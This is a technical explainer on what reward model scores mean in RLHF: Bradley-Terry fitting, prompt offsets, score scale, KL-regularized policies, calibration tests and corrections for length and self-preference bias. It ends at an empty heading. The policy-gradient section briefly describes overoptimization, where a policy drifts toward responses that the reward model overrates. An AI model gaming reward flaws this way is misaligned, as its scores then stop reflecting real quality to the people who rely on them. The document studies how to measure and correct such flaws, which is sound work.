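# What reward model scores mean: calibration, scale and the limits of pairwise accuracy

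## What training on comparisons fixes and leaves open

A reward model gives a numerical score to a response to a prompt. Developers train one when they want to improve a quality of a language model's answers that no program can check, such as tone or helpfulness. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides the standard procedure, known as RLHF, into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect preferences between responses and fit a reward model to them. Finally, they use the reward model's score as a training signal to adjust the language model, called the policy, so that its responses score higher. In mathematics and coding, an automatic checker can often supply the signal instead, so reward models matter most where no such checker exists.

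To produce training data for a reward model, a labeler, who may be a person or another AI model, reads a prompt with two responses and picks the better one. The prompt, the chosen response and the rejected response together form a preference pair. Developers collect choices because people find them easier to give than the alternatives. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a statistical survey that shares its title with Lambert's book, point out that comparing two candidate answers often takes much less effort than writing an ideal one. Because preference pairs contain no scores, deriving scores from them requires a statistical assumption about how hidden scores produce visible choices, and what a score means depends on that assumption.

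### From choices to scores

The usual assumption is the Bradley-Terry model, published in 1952 for ranking competitors from the results of their matches. It gives each item a positive strength p and sets the chance that A beats B at p(A) / (p(A) + p(B)). Writing each strength as e raised to a score r, and dividing top and bottom by the first term, gives

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))) = σ(r(A) − r(B)).

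Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The formula depends only on the score gap, r(A) − r(B). It gives A a 50% chance of being chosen when the gap is 0, 73% when it is 1, 88% when it is 2 and 95% when it is 3.

It is not obvious that a formula for matches should describe people reading text. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, set out what one has to believe:

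- Every response to a given prompt has one fixed utility.
- Each annotator adds a personal bias to the utility of each response and picks the response with the higher total.
- The difference between the two biases follows a standard logistic distribution, with a fresh draw for every comparison.

A randomly drawn annotator then picks A whenever the bias in favor of B is smaller than A's lead in utility, which happens with probability σ of the lead. The difference between two biases is logistic if, for instance, all the biases are independent draws from Gumbel distributions (lopsided bell curves) of equal width. With Gaussian noise, the same argument gives Thurstone's 1927 model, so the choice of curve is partly a matter of convenience. Sun and colleagues add that the logistic formula also follows if the randomness lies in the act of judging rather than in the choice of annotator. A predicted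 73% can therefore mean that 73 people in 100 would pick A, or that one wavering person would pick A 73 times in 100. If each pair gets only one label, there is no way to tell from the data which is true.

Training looks for the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. Taking logarithms and flipping the sign turns this into a loss to minimize, averaged over all preference pairs:

loss = −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)),

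where x is the prompt. The reward model itself is normally a language model with a small linear layer on top, which converts the network's final internal state into one number.

The network matters more here than the formula suggests, because a preference dataset has too few comparisons to estimate each response's score separately. Sun and colleagues contrast reward modeling with a public leaderboard on which 130 language models had played over 1.7 million matches, more than 26,000 per model on average, which is enough to estimate each model's score from its own record. In a preference dataset, a response is typically compared with one other response, once. N responses then give N/2 comparisons, while estimating N separate scores takes on the order of N log N. A reward model instead predicts scores from features of the text, so the score of any one response rests mostly on labels given to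 other, similar responses.

The assumption of a fixed utility can also fail. Suppose people prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. The scores would have to satisfy r(A) > r(B) > r(C) > r(A), which is impossible, so no scalar reward model can capture such cycles perfectly, as *Mind the Gap* (2026) notes. Training still produces scores, but a theorem in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) shows that if preferences do not fit the Bradley-Terry model, the best-fitting scores depend on the distribution from which the responses came. Two teams with identical labelers and unlimited data could end up with different score gaps for the same pair of responses, only because they drew their training responses from different language models.

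### The prompt offset

Even when every assumption holds, adding a constant to all of a reward model's scores for one prompt doesn't change the loss. Suppose the model scores two responses to one prompt at 2 and 1, and two responses to another prompt at −3 and −4. Both gaps equal 1, so both predict a 73% preference for the higher-scoring response, and each pair contributes 0.31 to the loss if the labelers chose that response. Adding 5 to both scores on the second prompt raises them to 2 and 1 but changes neither the predictions nor the loss.

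*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) defines two reward functions as equivalent if their difference depends only on the prompt, and shows that equivalent reward functions imply the same preferences. This difference is the prompt offset, a constant that one can add to all scores for one prompt without changing any predicted preference. Each prompt has its own offset, and more labels of the same kind cannot determine it. The training data are therefore consistent with a response that scores −3 on one prompt being excellent and a response that scores 2 on another being poor.

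A trained reward model still gives each prompt a definite score level. *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment* (Hong, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a separate Bradley-Terry model for each prompt, joined by one set of network parameters. These shared parameters set the levels, which therefore depend on the starting weights, the architecture and any regularization. Some developers impose a convention. Rafailov and colleagues mention earlier work that shifts rewards so that they average zero on every prompt, and Hong and colleagues add a penalty that pushes the scores in each training batch to sum to zero, mainly to limit extreme values. These conventions fix where zero lies but add no evidence about whether the answers to a given prompt are good. That evidence would require a different kind of label, such as comparisons between responses to different prompts.

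### The unit of score

Training constrains the gaps between scores better than their levels, because the loss depends on the gaps. The gaps are measured in units of the model's assumed noise. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) derives the Bradley-Terry model as a special case of a wider family in which the noise has an adjustable scale s and the predicted preference is σ(gap/s). The Bradley-Terry model sets s to 1.

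Suppose the utilities of two responses differ by 2. Careful labelers, with noise scale s = 1, choose the better response 88% of the time, while hasty labelers, with s = 2, choose it 73% of the time. A reward model trained with s fixed at 1 will give the same two responses a score gap of 2 if it learns from the careful group and 1 if it learns from the hasty group. Each unit of score gap multiplies the odds that labelers prefer the higher-scoring response by e, or about 2.7, but it represents a fixed difference in quality only if noise is equally strong everywhere. A trivial flaw that everyone notices, such as a typo in an otherwise identical answer, can produce a larger score gap than a serious flaw that divides the labelers.

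Noise in the labels also makes reward gaps measurable. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, compared how much different kinds of feedback reveal about a reward function. Labelers who never err reveal only the order of the options. If labelers err more often when two options are close in reward, their error rates also reveal the distances between options. Skalse and colleagues warn that this result relies heavily on the precise form of the noise and on infinite data, with many labels for every pair.

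Real datasets are far from that limit. If a share q of labelers prefers A, the average loss is smallest when the predicted preference equals q, which corresponds to a score gap of log(q/(1 − q)). This best gap is 1.4 for 80% agreement and 4.6 for 99%. At 100% there is no best gap, because the loss keeps falling as the gap widens. The slope of the loss shrinks from about 0.27 at a gap of 1 to 0.007 at a gap of 5 but never reaches zero, so further training keeps pushing the two scores apart, though more and more weakly. *Margin Matching Preference Optimization* (2024) notes that the standard loss treats each chosen response as a certain winner, a target that only an infinite gap can meet.

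The labels for a pair can all agree even when people's preferences are divided. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, give the example of a true preference of 80% that appears as 100% in a small sample. With three labels per pair, this happens about half the time (0.8 cubed is 0.51). With one label per pair, the observed preference is always either 100% or 0%.

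In practice, several things keep the gaps finite. Because all pairs are scored by the same network, similar pairs with opposite labels limit each other's gaps. Developers usually make only one pass over the data to avoid overfitting, and they may regularize. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) adds a term to the loss that guarantees a finite optimum. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues conclude that ordinary reward models are underfit, and that this is useful because it prevents the policy from being optimized toward infinite rewards. Underfitting also means that a fitted gap depends partly on how labelers disagreed and partly on when training stopped.

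### How the policy responds to scores

A developer who simply maximized the score would push the policy toward whatever the reward model overrates, a failure known as overoptimization. The standard objective therefore includes a penalty for moving away from the reference policy, which is the policy before optimization:

average score − β × KL divergence from the reference policy.

KL divergence measures how far the policy's distribution over responses has moved from where it started. It is the average, over responses sampled from the current policy, of the logarithm of the ratio of each response's current probability to its original probability. The coefficient β sets how strongly this divergence is penalized.

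This problem has an exact solution. Fix a prompt x, write π₀(y) for the reference policy's probability of response y and π(y) for the new one, and maximize the sum over all responses of π(y) × [r(y) − β log(π(y)/π₀(y))], subject to the probabilities adding up to 1. Setting the derivative with respect to π(y) to zero, with a multiplier λ for the constraint, gives

r(y) − β(log(π(y)/π₀(y)) + 1) + λ = 0.

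Solving for π(y) and choosing λ so that the total is 1 yields

π(y) = π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is the sum of the numerator over all responses to the prompt. *EXACT* (2026) contains this derivation and adds that the solution is unique, because the objective is strictly concave. The formula has the shape of a Bayesian update, as *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) observes, with the reference policy as the prior and exp(r/β) in the place of the likelihood. Practical algorithms such as proximal policy optimization (PPO) only approximate it.

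Adding an offset c to the score of every response to a prompt multiplies both the numerator and Z(x) by exp(c/β), so the offset cancels. Comparison data leave this offset undetermined, but that is harmless here because the policy doesn't depend on it. Doubling all scores does change the policy. It has the same effect as halving β, since exp(2r/β) equals exp(r/(β/2)).

The optimal policy's odds of producing one response rather than another equal the reference policy's odds times exp(gap/β), where the gap is the difference between the two responses' scores. If the reference policy finds A and B equally likely and the gap is 1, then β = 1 gives a policy that produces them in the ratio 73 to 27. Doubling the scores or halving β gives 88 to 12, and at β = 0.1 the ratio exceeds 22,000 to 1. The effect of β therefore depends on the scale of the reward model's scores, and a developer who keeps the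 same β for a new reward model with wider gaps unintentionally loosens the penalty. Retuning β fixes this if the gaps are wider by the same factor on every prompt, but not if they are too wide on some prompts and too narrow on others.

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues raise a deeper objection to using score gaps to train the policy. Raising agreement from 95% to 98% adds about as much score as raising it from 50% to 73%, so optimization rewards making a strong preference nearly unanimous about as much as turning an even split into a clear preference. If the gap is infinite, the losing response gets probability zero whatever the value of β, so the penalty no longer constrains the policy.

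Direct preference optimization (DPO) also uses the cancellation of the offset. Rafailov and colleagues rearranged the formula to express the reward as β log(π(y)/π₀(y)) + β log Z(x). The second term depends only on the prompt, so it drops out of the Bradley-Terry loss, and DPO can fit the policy directly to preference pairs without a separate reward model.

Training with a reward model usually uses policy gradients. The policy produces responses, the reward model scores them, and an update raises the probability of responses in proportion to their scores. A prompt offset adds the same amount to every response's score, so it has no effect on the average update because probabilities must sum to 1. It does add noise in a finite sample, so developers subtract a baseline, which is an estimate of the expected score on that prompt.

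### Three questions called calibration

People who ask whether a reward model is calibrated may have any of three questions in mind.

Gap calibration is how closely the preference rates predicted from score gaps match the observed rates. Among pairs with a gap of 1, labelers should prefer the higher-scoring response about 73% of the time. Level comparability is whether a score means the same quality on different prompts, such as a score of 2 on a request for a poem and a score of 2 on a medical question. Uncertainty calibration applies to reward models that output an uncertainty estimate with each score, and is whether their errors are as large as those estimates predict. The relevant uncertainty is epistemic, which more data could remove, unlike disagreement among labelers. A gap of zero may mean that people split evenly over a familiar kind of pair, or that the training data contained nothing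 like either response, and the two scores alone don't show which.

A reward model can pass one of these tests and fail another. Adding a different random constant to each prompt's scores ruins level comparability but doesn't change gap calibration. Gap calibration also doesn't guarantee that a model is useful. A model that gives every response the same score predicts a 50% chance that the first response in a pair is preferred, and if the responses are in random order, the observed rate will also be 50%.

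Pairwise accuracy, the most common measure of reward models, doesn't measure any of the three. It is the share of response pairs that the reward model ranks as the labels do. It stays the same if a constant is added to every score for a prompt, if all scores are doubled, or if scores change in any other way that preserves their order within each prompt. A gap of 0.01 in the right direction counts as much as a gap of 10. Label noise also limits pairwise accuracy. If only 73% of labelers agree on each pair, a perfect reward model will match 73% of single labels.

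### Which uses depend on what

Whether any of this matters depends on how the scores are used. Skalse and colleagues propose a test that carries over well to this setting. The ambiguity in the data is harmless for a given use if every reward function compatible with the data leads to the same result. Best-of-n sampling, which means drawing n responses and keeping the one with the highest score, passes easily. Sun and colleagues argue on these grounds that a reward model meant for picking good responses only needs to rank them correctly, and that the Bradley-Terry loss is one of several ways to achieve this.

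Other uses require more. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (Roitman, 2026), a practitioner's guide to small, fast decision models, counts reward models among them and lists routing and safety gating alongside reranking as typical tasks. Routing and filtering each have several versions with different requirements.

| Use of the score | Ranking within a prompt | Size of gaps | Absolute level |
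|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n sampling | Yes | No | No |
| Policy gradient training with a KL penalty | Yes | Yes, relative to β | No |
| Data filtering: keep the best response to each prompt | Yes | No | No |
| Data filtering: keep everything above one cutoff | Yes | No | Yes |
| Routing: run several models, keep the best response | Yes | No | No |
| Routing: use a costlier model if the expected gain justifies the price | Yes | Yes | No |
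| Routing: escalate if a cheap model's response scores too low | Yes | No | Yes |
| Refusal threshold: withhold responses below a fixed score | Yes | No | Yes |

Some uses of reward model scores depend on their absolute level, about which ordinary preference pairs provide no information. A single cutoff over a whole dataset may select prompts with high offsets instead of good responses, and a refusal threshold may block sound answers to one kind of question while letting through bad answers to another. Such cutoffs make more sense for outcome reward models, which Lambert treats as a separate class. These models are trained on responses individually labeled correct or incorrect, so their output estimates the probability that a response is correct. If that estimate is accurate, a low value means the same thing on every prompt.

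## Whether score gaps match how often people agree

A labeler picks one response or the other, so a single comparison can't confirm or refute the preference rate that a score gap predicts. Testers therefore check gap calibration by grouping many pairs with similar gaps and comparing the predicted rate with the observed one.

### Expected calibration error

The usual summary of such a test is the expected calibration error (ECE). For each pair, the tester computes the reward model's confidence, which is the predicted probability that people prefer the higher-scoring response. The tester then sorts the pairs into bins by confidence, often ten bins of equal width, and finds the accuracy in each bin, meaning the share of pairs in which the labels favor the higher-scoring response. ECE is the average difference between the two, weighted by the number of pairs in each bin:

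ECE = sum over bins of (pairs in bin / all pairs) × |average confidence − accuracy|.

Suppose a test set has 600 pairs with a gap of 1 and 400 pairs with a gap of 2. The reward model predicts 73% agreement for the first group and 88% for the second, but labelers choose the higher-scoring response only 60% and 70% of the time. The errors are 13 and 18 percentage points, so ECE is 0.6 × 13 + 0.4 × 18 = 15 points.

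If σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) is used as the confidence, every pair with a value above 50% counts as correct, regardless of the model's quality. This mistake is easy to make because datasets usually list the chosen response first. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (Shen, Sharma and Qin, 2024) and *RewardUQ* (2026), a framework for comparing reward models that estimate their own uncertainty, avoid it by entering each pair twice, once in each order and with opposite labels.

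ECE can also miss errors that cancel. Suppose that, among pairs with a score gap of 2, people prefer the higher-scored response in 98% of coding pairs and 78% of poetry pairs. If the two kinds are equally common, the bin averages 88%, which matches the predicted rate, so the model looks perfectly calibrated in that bin.

### Rescaling by a temperature

In the example, a gap of 2 should have predicted 70% agreement. A gap of log(0.7/0.3), or 0.85, predicts 70%, so dividing all scores by about 2.4 corrects the prediction. The same division turns a gap of 1 into 0.42, which predicts 60%, and ECE falls from 15 points to almost zero. Dividing scores this way is called temperature scaling, and the divisor is the temperature.

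The division doesn't change any rankings, so pairwise accuracy in the example is 64% before and after. A reward model can therefore have good accuracy and poor calibration, or the reverse.

Developers fit the temperature on labeled data held out of training. *Know What You Don't Know* (2025) describes doing this for models that score individual reasoning steps, by choosing the value that minimizes a measure such as the Brier score, the average squared difference between predicted probability and outcome. In *WildReward*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) use a variant called Platt scaling on a reward model they trained on users' reactions in real conversations. They predict σ(a × gap + b), fit a and b on half of a benchmark and measure calibration on the other half. This tests whether gaps can be converted into accurate probabilities, which is a weaker property than giving accurate probabilities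 without conversion. The extra term b is also awkward for pairs, because any nonzero value predicts an uneven split between two responses with equal scores.

A more flexible method, isotonic regression, fits a step function that never decreases. It can correct a model that is overconfident at large gaps and underconfident at small ones. But the result is hard to use as a reward, because policy training needs a score for each response, so the gap between A and C must equal the gap between A and B plus the gap between B and C. Among increasing corrections that depend only on the gap, only multiplication by a constant preserves this sum.

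Fitting a temperature rescales every score gap by the same factor, so it can't fix gaps that are too wide on some pairs and too narrow on others. In policy training, it has the same effect as changing the penalty coefficient β.

### The RewardBench 2 test

RewardBench 2 is a benchmark of prompts that mostly come with four responses each, one of them correct. In May 2026, Thies, Bengs and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated Preference Learning*, used it to test the Bradley-Terry reward models on its public leaderboard. They needed a way to turn four scores into probabilities, and took the Plackett-Luce model, which extends the Bradley-Terry model to more than two items. The probability that response i is the best of the four is

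exp(r(i)) / (exp(r(1)) + exp(r(2)) + exp(r(3)) + exp(r(4))).

Scores of 2, 1, 0 and 0 give probabilities of 61%, 22%, 8% and 8%. Doubling the scores gives 85%, 12%, 2% and 2% with the same order. The prompt offset cancels, as it does for pairs. (The paper's appendix prints the formula without the exponentials, but raw scores can be negative and would then not yield probabilities, so the exponential form is presumably the one that Thies and colleagues computed.)

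With more than two responses, calibration can mean several things. Thies and colleagues call a model full-rank calibrated if, among cases where it predicts the same distribution over complete orderings, each ordering occurs as often as predicted. Sub-k calibration requires the same for the order of any k items, so k = 2 covers pairwise preferences. Top-k calibration concerns which items take the first k places. Each notion also has a weaker version in which each predicted probability is checked separately. For example, a weather forecaster meets the weaker standard if it rains on 30% of days with a 30% forecast, even if it rains on 20% of those days in summer and 40% in winter.

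Full-rank calibration implies the other notions, but pairwise calibration does not imply top-1 calibration. Suppose all six orderings of responses A, B and C are equally common. A model gives probability 1/3 each to A-B-C and C-B-A, and 1/12 to each of the other four. Its pairwise predictions are all 50%, which is correct, but it predicts that B will come first in 1/6 of cases when the true rate is 1/3. A reward model with one score per response can't make exactly this mistake, but extending its predictions from pairs to larger sets requires a strong assumption that the odds between two responses stay the same regardless of which other responses are available. In a separate experiment on rankings of films and political parties, Thies and colleagues found that a method trained on pairs was well calibrated on pairs, but poorly calibrated once they converted its predictions into Plackett-Luce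 strengths.

The reward model test covers only the weaker form of top-1 calibration. Each prompt contributes four predictions, one per response. ECE, calculated with ten bins, measures how far these predictions are from how often the response was the correct one. Thies and colleagues left out a category of prompts with several correct answers, along with two models whose training method doesn't produce Plackett-Luce scores.

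The ten best-calibrated models also tended to be accurate. Across models, the ranking by ECE correlated most strongly, though imperfectly, with the overall leaderboard score. Among the benchmark's categories, the correlation was strongest for safety and for spotting off-topic answers, and weakest for mathematics and for following precise instructions. Thies and colleagues suggest that quality varies more gradually in the first two categories, while in the other two a small error can make a nearly perfect answer wrong, so confidence is a poorer guide to correctness there.

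Existing models show this correlation, but the measure doesn't guarantee it. As with pairs, a model that gave every response the same score would have an ECE of zero, because exactly a quarter of the responses are correct. A model with a high ECE may need only a different temperature.

The labels also limit what the test can show about human agreement, because they mark one response as correct without recording what share of people would choose it. Suppose 30% of labelers prefer a fluent but wrong proof to the correct one. A reward model that matched these labelers would give the correct proof a 70% chance of being preferred, and would look underconfident on a benchmark where the correct proof always wins.

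### Tests against human choices

Earlier tests used people's choices as the standard. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic trained reward models on crowdworkers' comparisons. They plotted the models' accuracy against score gap and compared it with the curve that the Bradley-Terry formula predicts. Models trained only on helpfulness comparisons followed the curve closely. Models trained on a mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons were slightly underconfident, meaning that crowdworkers agreed with them more often than the formula predicted. Bai and colleagues concluded that the scores were trustworthy predictions of human preference, but only for responses resembling the training data and within the range of scores tested.

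They also reported that calibration worsens at higher scores. Part of their evidence was that accuracy fell when they kept only pairs in which both responses scored highly. They note that two high-scoring responses tend to have similar scores. Even a perfectly calibrated model is less accurate when scores are close, so accuracy could fall without calibration getting worse. The models also made some confident mistakes despite good average calibration. In one case, they scored a fluent account of US elections containing subtle errors well above an honest admission of ignorance.

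In *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models* (2023), LeVine, Pikus and colleagues at the data company Scale AI tested an open reward model on data unlike its training data. They took a set of human comparisons between English summaries and translated the prompts, the responses or both into French, Spanish and German.

| Prompts | Responses | Accuracy | ECE |
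|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 72.3% | 14.5% |
| Translated | English | 70.3% | 10.8% |
| English | Translated | 65.7% | 20.0% |
| Translated | Translated | 64.4% | 19.8% |

Unfamiliar responses did more harm than unfamiliar prompts. To vary the distance from the training data, LeVine and colleagues also inserted, deleted and replaced words at random. When they altered the responses slightly, accuracy fell faster than confidence, so the model became overconfident. When they altered the responses heavily, confidence fell too, and ECE dropped below its level on intact text because the score gaps had shrunk to match the model's poor accuracy on garbled summaries.

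A low ECE can also come from worse training data. Shen and colleagues swapped the chosen and rejected responses in 30% of the pairs in UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. Reward models trained on this data kept 93% to 95% of their best accuracy, and in the one case with reported figures, ECE fell from 0.183 to 0.086. On another dataset, one model kept only 79% of its best accuracy.

Most of this follows from the Bradley-Terry loss. If a share q of labelers prefers A, swapping 30% of labels at random changes the share to 0.7q + 0.3(1 − q). Unanimous agreement becomes 70%, 80% agreement becomes 62%, and an even split stays even. The majority choice stays the same, so with enough data the ranking does too. But the score gap that minimizes the loss for a unanimous pair falls from infinity to 0.85. Label noise therefore shrinks overconfident gaps much as a temperature does, but it discards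 information, while a temperature can be fitted after training without reducing accuracy.

Neither remedy helps a reward model distinguish pairs on which people agree from pairs on which they split. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied two datasets with several human judgments per pair, MultiPref and HelpSteer2. After setting aside pairs with only ties or slight preferences, they found that annotators disagreed about which response was better in 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs. In a sample they read closely, most disagreements were differences of taste rather than careless errors, and over 75% involved matters such as the level of detail or an ambiguous request.

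Reward models often gave large score gaps to pairs that annotators disagreed on or called a tie. One model, trained on the annotators' combined ratings, had an average gap of 1.57 on pairs where annotators agreed and 1.34 on pairs where they were strongly divided. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, a leading open model at the time, gave its preferred response an average 84% probability of being better on pairs with a clear favorite and 76% on pairs that most annotators called a tie.

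One likely cause is the common practice of reducing several judgments to a majority vote, which treats a 3-to-1 split as a certain win. Zhang and colleagues also trained Bradley-Terry models on every individual judgment. On MultiPref, the average prediction fell from 79% to 67% for clear favorites and from 66% to 58% for ties, so the score gaps shrank without separating the two groups any better. Their models that predict a distribution of ratings for each response did better, improving the detection of divided pairs by 0.16 on AUROC, a scale on which 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

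### Correcting a known bias

When a reward model overrates a particular kind of response, some score gaps have the wrong sign, and rescaling can't fix that. The correction has to change the scores of some responses relative to others, and deciding by how much requires an outside standard.

*CHARM* (Zhu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) takes its human win rates from Chatbot Arena, a website where people put a question to two anonymous language models and vote for the better answer. The site converts the votes into ratings using Elo, a system from chess in which a lead of d points implies a win rate of 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)). A lead of 100 points, for example, implies a win rate of 64%. The Elo formula is the Bradley-Terry formula in different units, with about 174 Elo points to one unit of reward score.

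Zhu and colleagues compared these ratings with the average scores that five reward models gave to various language models' answers. The two generally rose together, but some language models scored far above their ratings. The clearest case was Gemma-2-9b-it-SimPO, a small model that had itself been trained on preference data. The correction works as follows:

1. Generate answers to the same prompts from the overrated model and a reference model, here GPT-4o-mini.
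2. Convert each score gap into a probability with σ and average over prompts. This gives the win rate that the scores imply.
3. Find the constant that, added to all the overrated model's scores, makes this win rate equal the one implied by the Elo ratings.
4. Relabel each pair according to the adjusted scores and train the reward model further on the result.

The Mismatch Degree measures the initial error. It is the difference between the win rates implied by the Elo ratings and by the reward model's scores, divided by the larger of the Elo win rate and its complement. If the ratings implied 45% and the scores 80%, the Mismatch Degree would be 35/55, or 0.64. It ranged from 0.16 to 0.64 among the five reward models.

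The most mismatched model, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, improved from 69.9% to 71.5% on RM-Bench, a benchmark of pairs with subtle differences, and from 68.7% to 73.9% on the benchmark's chat questions. Training on the same answers without the constant raised the overall score only to 70.0%, so the extra data alone doesn't explain the gain. The least mismatched model got slightly worse. Zhu and colleagues also used the Skywork model to label data for direct preference optimization of a 7-billion-parameter policy. The policy scored 72.1% on a test of instruction following before this training, 72.3% after training on the original reward model's labels and 74.5% after training on the corrected model's labels.

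A single constant doesn't fit every category equally well, though. The Mismatch Degree ranged from 0.32 on mathematics and reasoning to 0.89 on factual questions, and fitting a separate constant for each category raised the RM-Bench result from 71.4% to 72.3%. The method can also correct for favoritism when the real problem is scale. Suppose a reward model doubles every gap, so that one language model's answers score 2 points above another's when they should score 1 point above. The implied win rate is then 88% instead of 73%. Subtracting 1 from the winner's scores makes the averages match, but the right correction is a temperature of 2, which halves every gap.

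The Arena ratings are an imperfect standard. Zhu and colleagues assume that Arena prompts represent real use, and they apply win rates from those prompts to answers on a different set. Voters may also reward style, in which case the correction would preserve that preference. The correction can also create new preferences, because the constant lowers the scores of everything typical of the overrated model, good or bad. Emoji appeared in 357 chosen and 150 rejected responses before the correction, and in 193 chosen and 313 rejected responses afterwards. The Elo ratings contain no evidence that people dislike emoji this much.

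*One Bias After Another* (2026) provides independent evidence for the underlying problem. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues measured how much more probable each response was under one language model than under a panel of others, and correlated this with the scores of five reward models. The correlations averaged about 0.1 in absolute value but reached 0.2 to 0.4 for particular language models.

Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, treat each score as the sum of a quality term and a bias that depends only on the response's length. They fit a smooth curve to the scores of many responses against length, using local regression, which gives nearby lengths the most weight. The curve's height at a given length is the estimated bias, which they subtract from the score. If a long response scores 0.8 higher than a short one, but the curve is 1.1 higher at the longer length,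 the corrected gap is −0.3 and the short response ranks higher. The method needs no new labels or training, and processing 300,000 responses takes 30 seconds on one processor.

Across 33 reward models, the correction raised accuracy on the original RewardBench by an average of 3.1 points, compared with 2.2 for a fixed penalty per character. The average size of the correlation between score and length fell from 0.29 to 0.02. Huang and colleagues then trained policies on preferences labeled with the corrected scores. For one pairing of policy and reward model, the win rate on AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which GPT-4 compares answers, rose from 41.8% to 51.4%, and the average answer shrank from 2,404 to 1,867 characters.

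That win rate is adjusted for length, so it favors methods that remove a preference for length. The correction assumes that longer responses are, on average, no better or worse than shorter ones. If longer answers are more complete, the estimated bias includes some real quality, and subtracting it makes the scores worse. Huang and colleagues acknowledge this and offer an adjustable constant for removing only part of the estimated bias, but choosing the constant requires knowing how much of the length effect people would endorse.

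Developers can also overcorrect for length bias. Fein and colleagues gave reward models a wrong answer to a school mathematics problem and a correct one that was either concise or wordy. An older model favored wordiness. Several newer ones, whose developers had curated the training data against length bias, penalized wordiness so much that they preferred the wrong answer more often when the correct one was wordy than when it was concise.

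Fein and colleagues' own remedy is to find the direction in the network's internal state that separates wordy from concise correct answers, and remove that component before the model computes a score. In a best-of-n test with 64 responses per prompt, this reduced the average correlation between score and length within a prompt from 0.10 to 0.04, and did better than Huang and colleagues' curve on both this measure and length-adjusted win rate. The prompt offset may be part of the reason, because the curve pools responses to many prompts. If prompts that call for long answers happen to have high offsets, the curve will slope upward even when the reward model doesn't give higher scores to longer answers to the same prompt.

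## Whether scores can be compared across prompts

Fitting one length curve to many prompts assumes that a given score means the same quality on every prompt, and so does filtering a dataset with a single cutoff. Suppose a reward model scores three answers to a request for a birthday message and three answers to a hard question about tax law. A careful reader would rate each set 3, 4 and 5 out of 5. The model gives the birthday messages scores of 2, 3 and 4, and the tax answers −2, −1 and 0. The gaps between answers to the same prompt match the reader's ratings, so pairwise accuracy is perfect. But a developer who keeps only answers that score above 1 will keep all three birthday messages, including the mediocre one, and discard all three tax answers, including the best one.

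### Where the levels come from

Ordinary preference pairs don't rule out score offsets between prompts, but these offsets aren't random. Hong and colleagues derive that the update from one preference pair pushes the network's final internal states for the chosen and rejected responses by equal amounts in opposite directions. The pair therefore doesn't directly change their average, which moves only as a side effect because the same weights process every other response.

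These side effects often help. If answers with invented facts lose on thousands of prompts, the network learns to lower the score of any answer that looks invented. On a new prompt where both answers are invented, both will then score low, even though no labeler compared them with anything better. But score levels are reliable only if the network generalizes well. A good answer to a hard tax question may be long, hedged and full of exceptions, and may score too low because it resembles answers that lost on easier prompts.

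Reward models generalize to new prompts partly by scoring qualities of the response that don't depend on the prompt. In *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF*, Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025) took an open reward model, QRM-Llama3-8B, and recomputed the score gaps between paired responses after replacing each prompt with others from the same dataset. The gaps stayed centered on their original values. Such a model's scores may look comparable across prompts because a fluent, well-organized response earns a similar bonus on every prompt, but they then reflect style more than how well each response answers its prompt. The test also can't detect an offset that a prompt adds to both responses' scores because, as *Poolwise* (2026) points out, the offset cancels when one score is subtracted from the other.

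### Labeling across prompts

Sun and colleagues propose dropping the rule that labelers compare only responses to the same prompt. A cross-prompt label might record that a certain tax answer is a better response to its question than a certain birthday message is to its request. The Bradley-Terry formula applies as before:

P(tax answer preferred to message) = σ(r(tax prompt, answer) − r(birthday prompt, message)).

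When labelers compare responses to different prompts, the two scores contain different offsets, which no longer cancel. In the example, the mediocre birthday message scores 2 and the best tax answer scores 0, so the reward model predicts an 88% chance that the birthday message wins. If labelers usually choose the tax answer, training will bring the two offsets closer together. Comparing responses to prompt A with responses to B, and responses to B with responses to C, also fixes the level of A relative to C. Once such chains connect every prompt, only a single constant, added to every score in the dataset, remains free. Zero is still arbitrary, but a score of 2 stands for the same quality on every prompt, provided that labelers judge all prompts by one standard.

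Sun and colleagues had a different reason for trying this. They assume that a labeler picks the truly better response with probability σ(β × difference in quality), where β measures the labeler's skill and is unrelated to the KL penalty. The labeler therefore makes fewer mistakes when the difference is larger. Responses to different prompts tend to differ more in quality, because average response quality also varies from prompt to prompt.

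Suppose that β is 1 and that the quality of responses to any one prompt follows a bell curve with variance 1. The difference in quality between two responses to the same prompt then has variance 2, and labelers judge 72.5% of such pairs correctly. If average quality also varies between prompts with variance 1, the difference between responses to different prompts has variance 4, and labelers judge 77.8% correctly. Sun and colleagues report 67.5% for the same-prompt case, but their own formula gives 72.5%, apparently because they used 1 instead of 2 as the variance of the difference. They prove that labelers are more accurate across prompts for any symmetric, single-peaked distribution of quality, as long as each extra unit of difference improves accuracy by less than the one before.

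Fewer labeling mistakes don't necessarily mean more information, though. When one response is strongly preferred, a correct label reveals little about how much better it is. For this reason, the error bound for score gaps in Sun and colleagues' convergence theorem grows as the preference probability moves from 50% toward 0% or 100%.

### What the experiment measured

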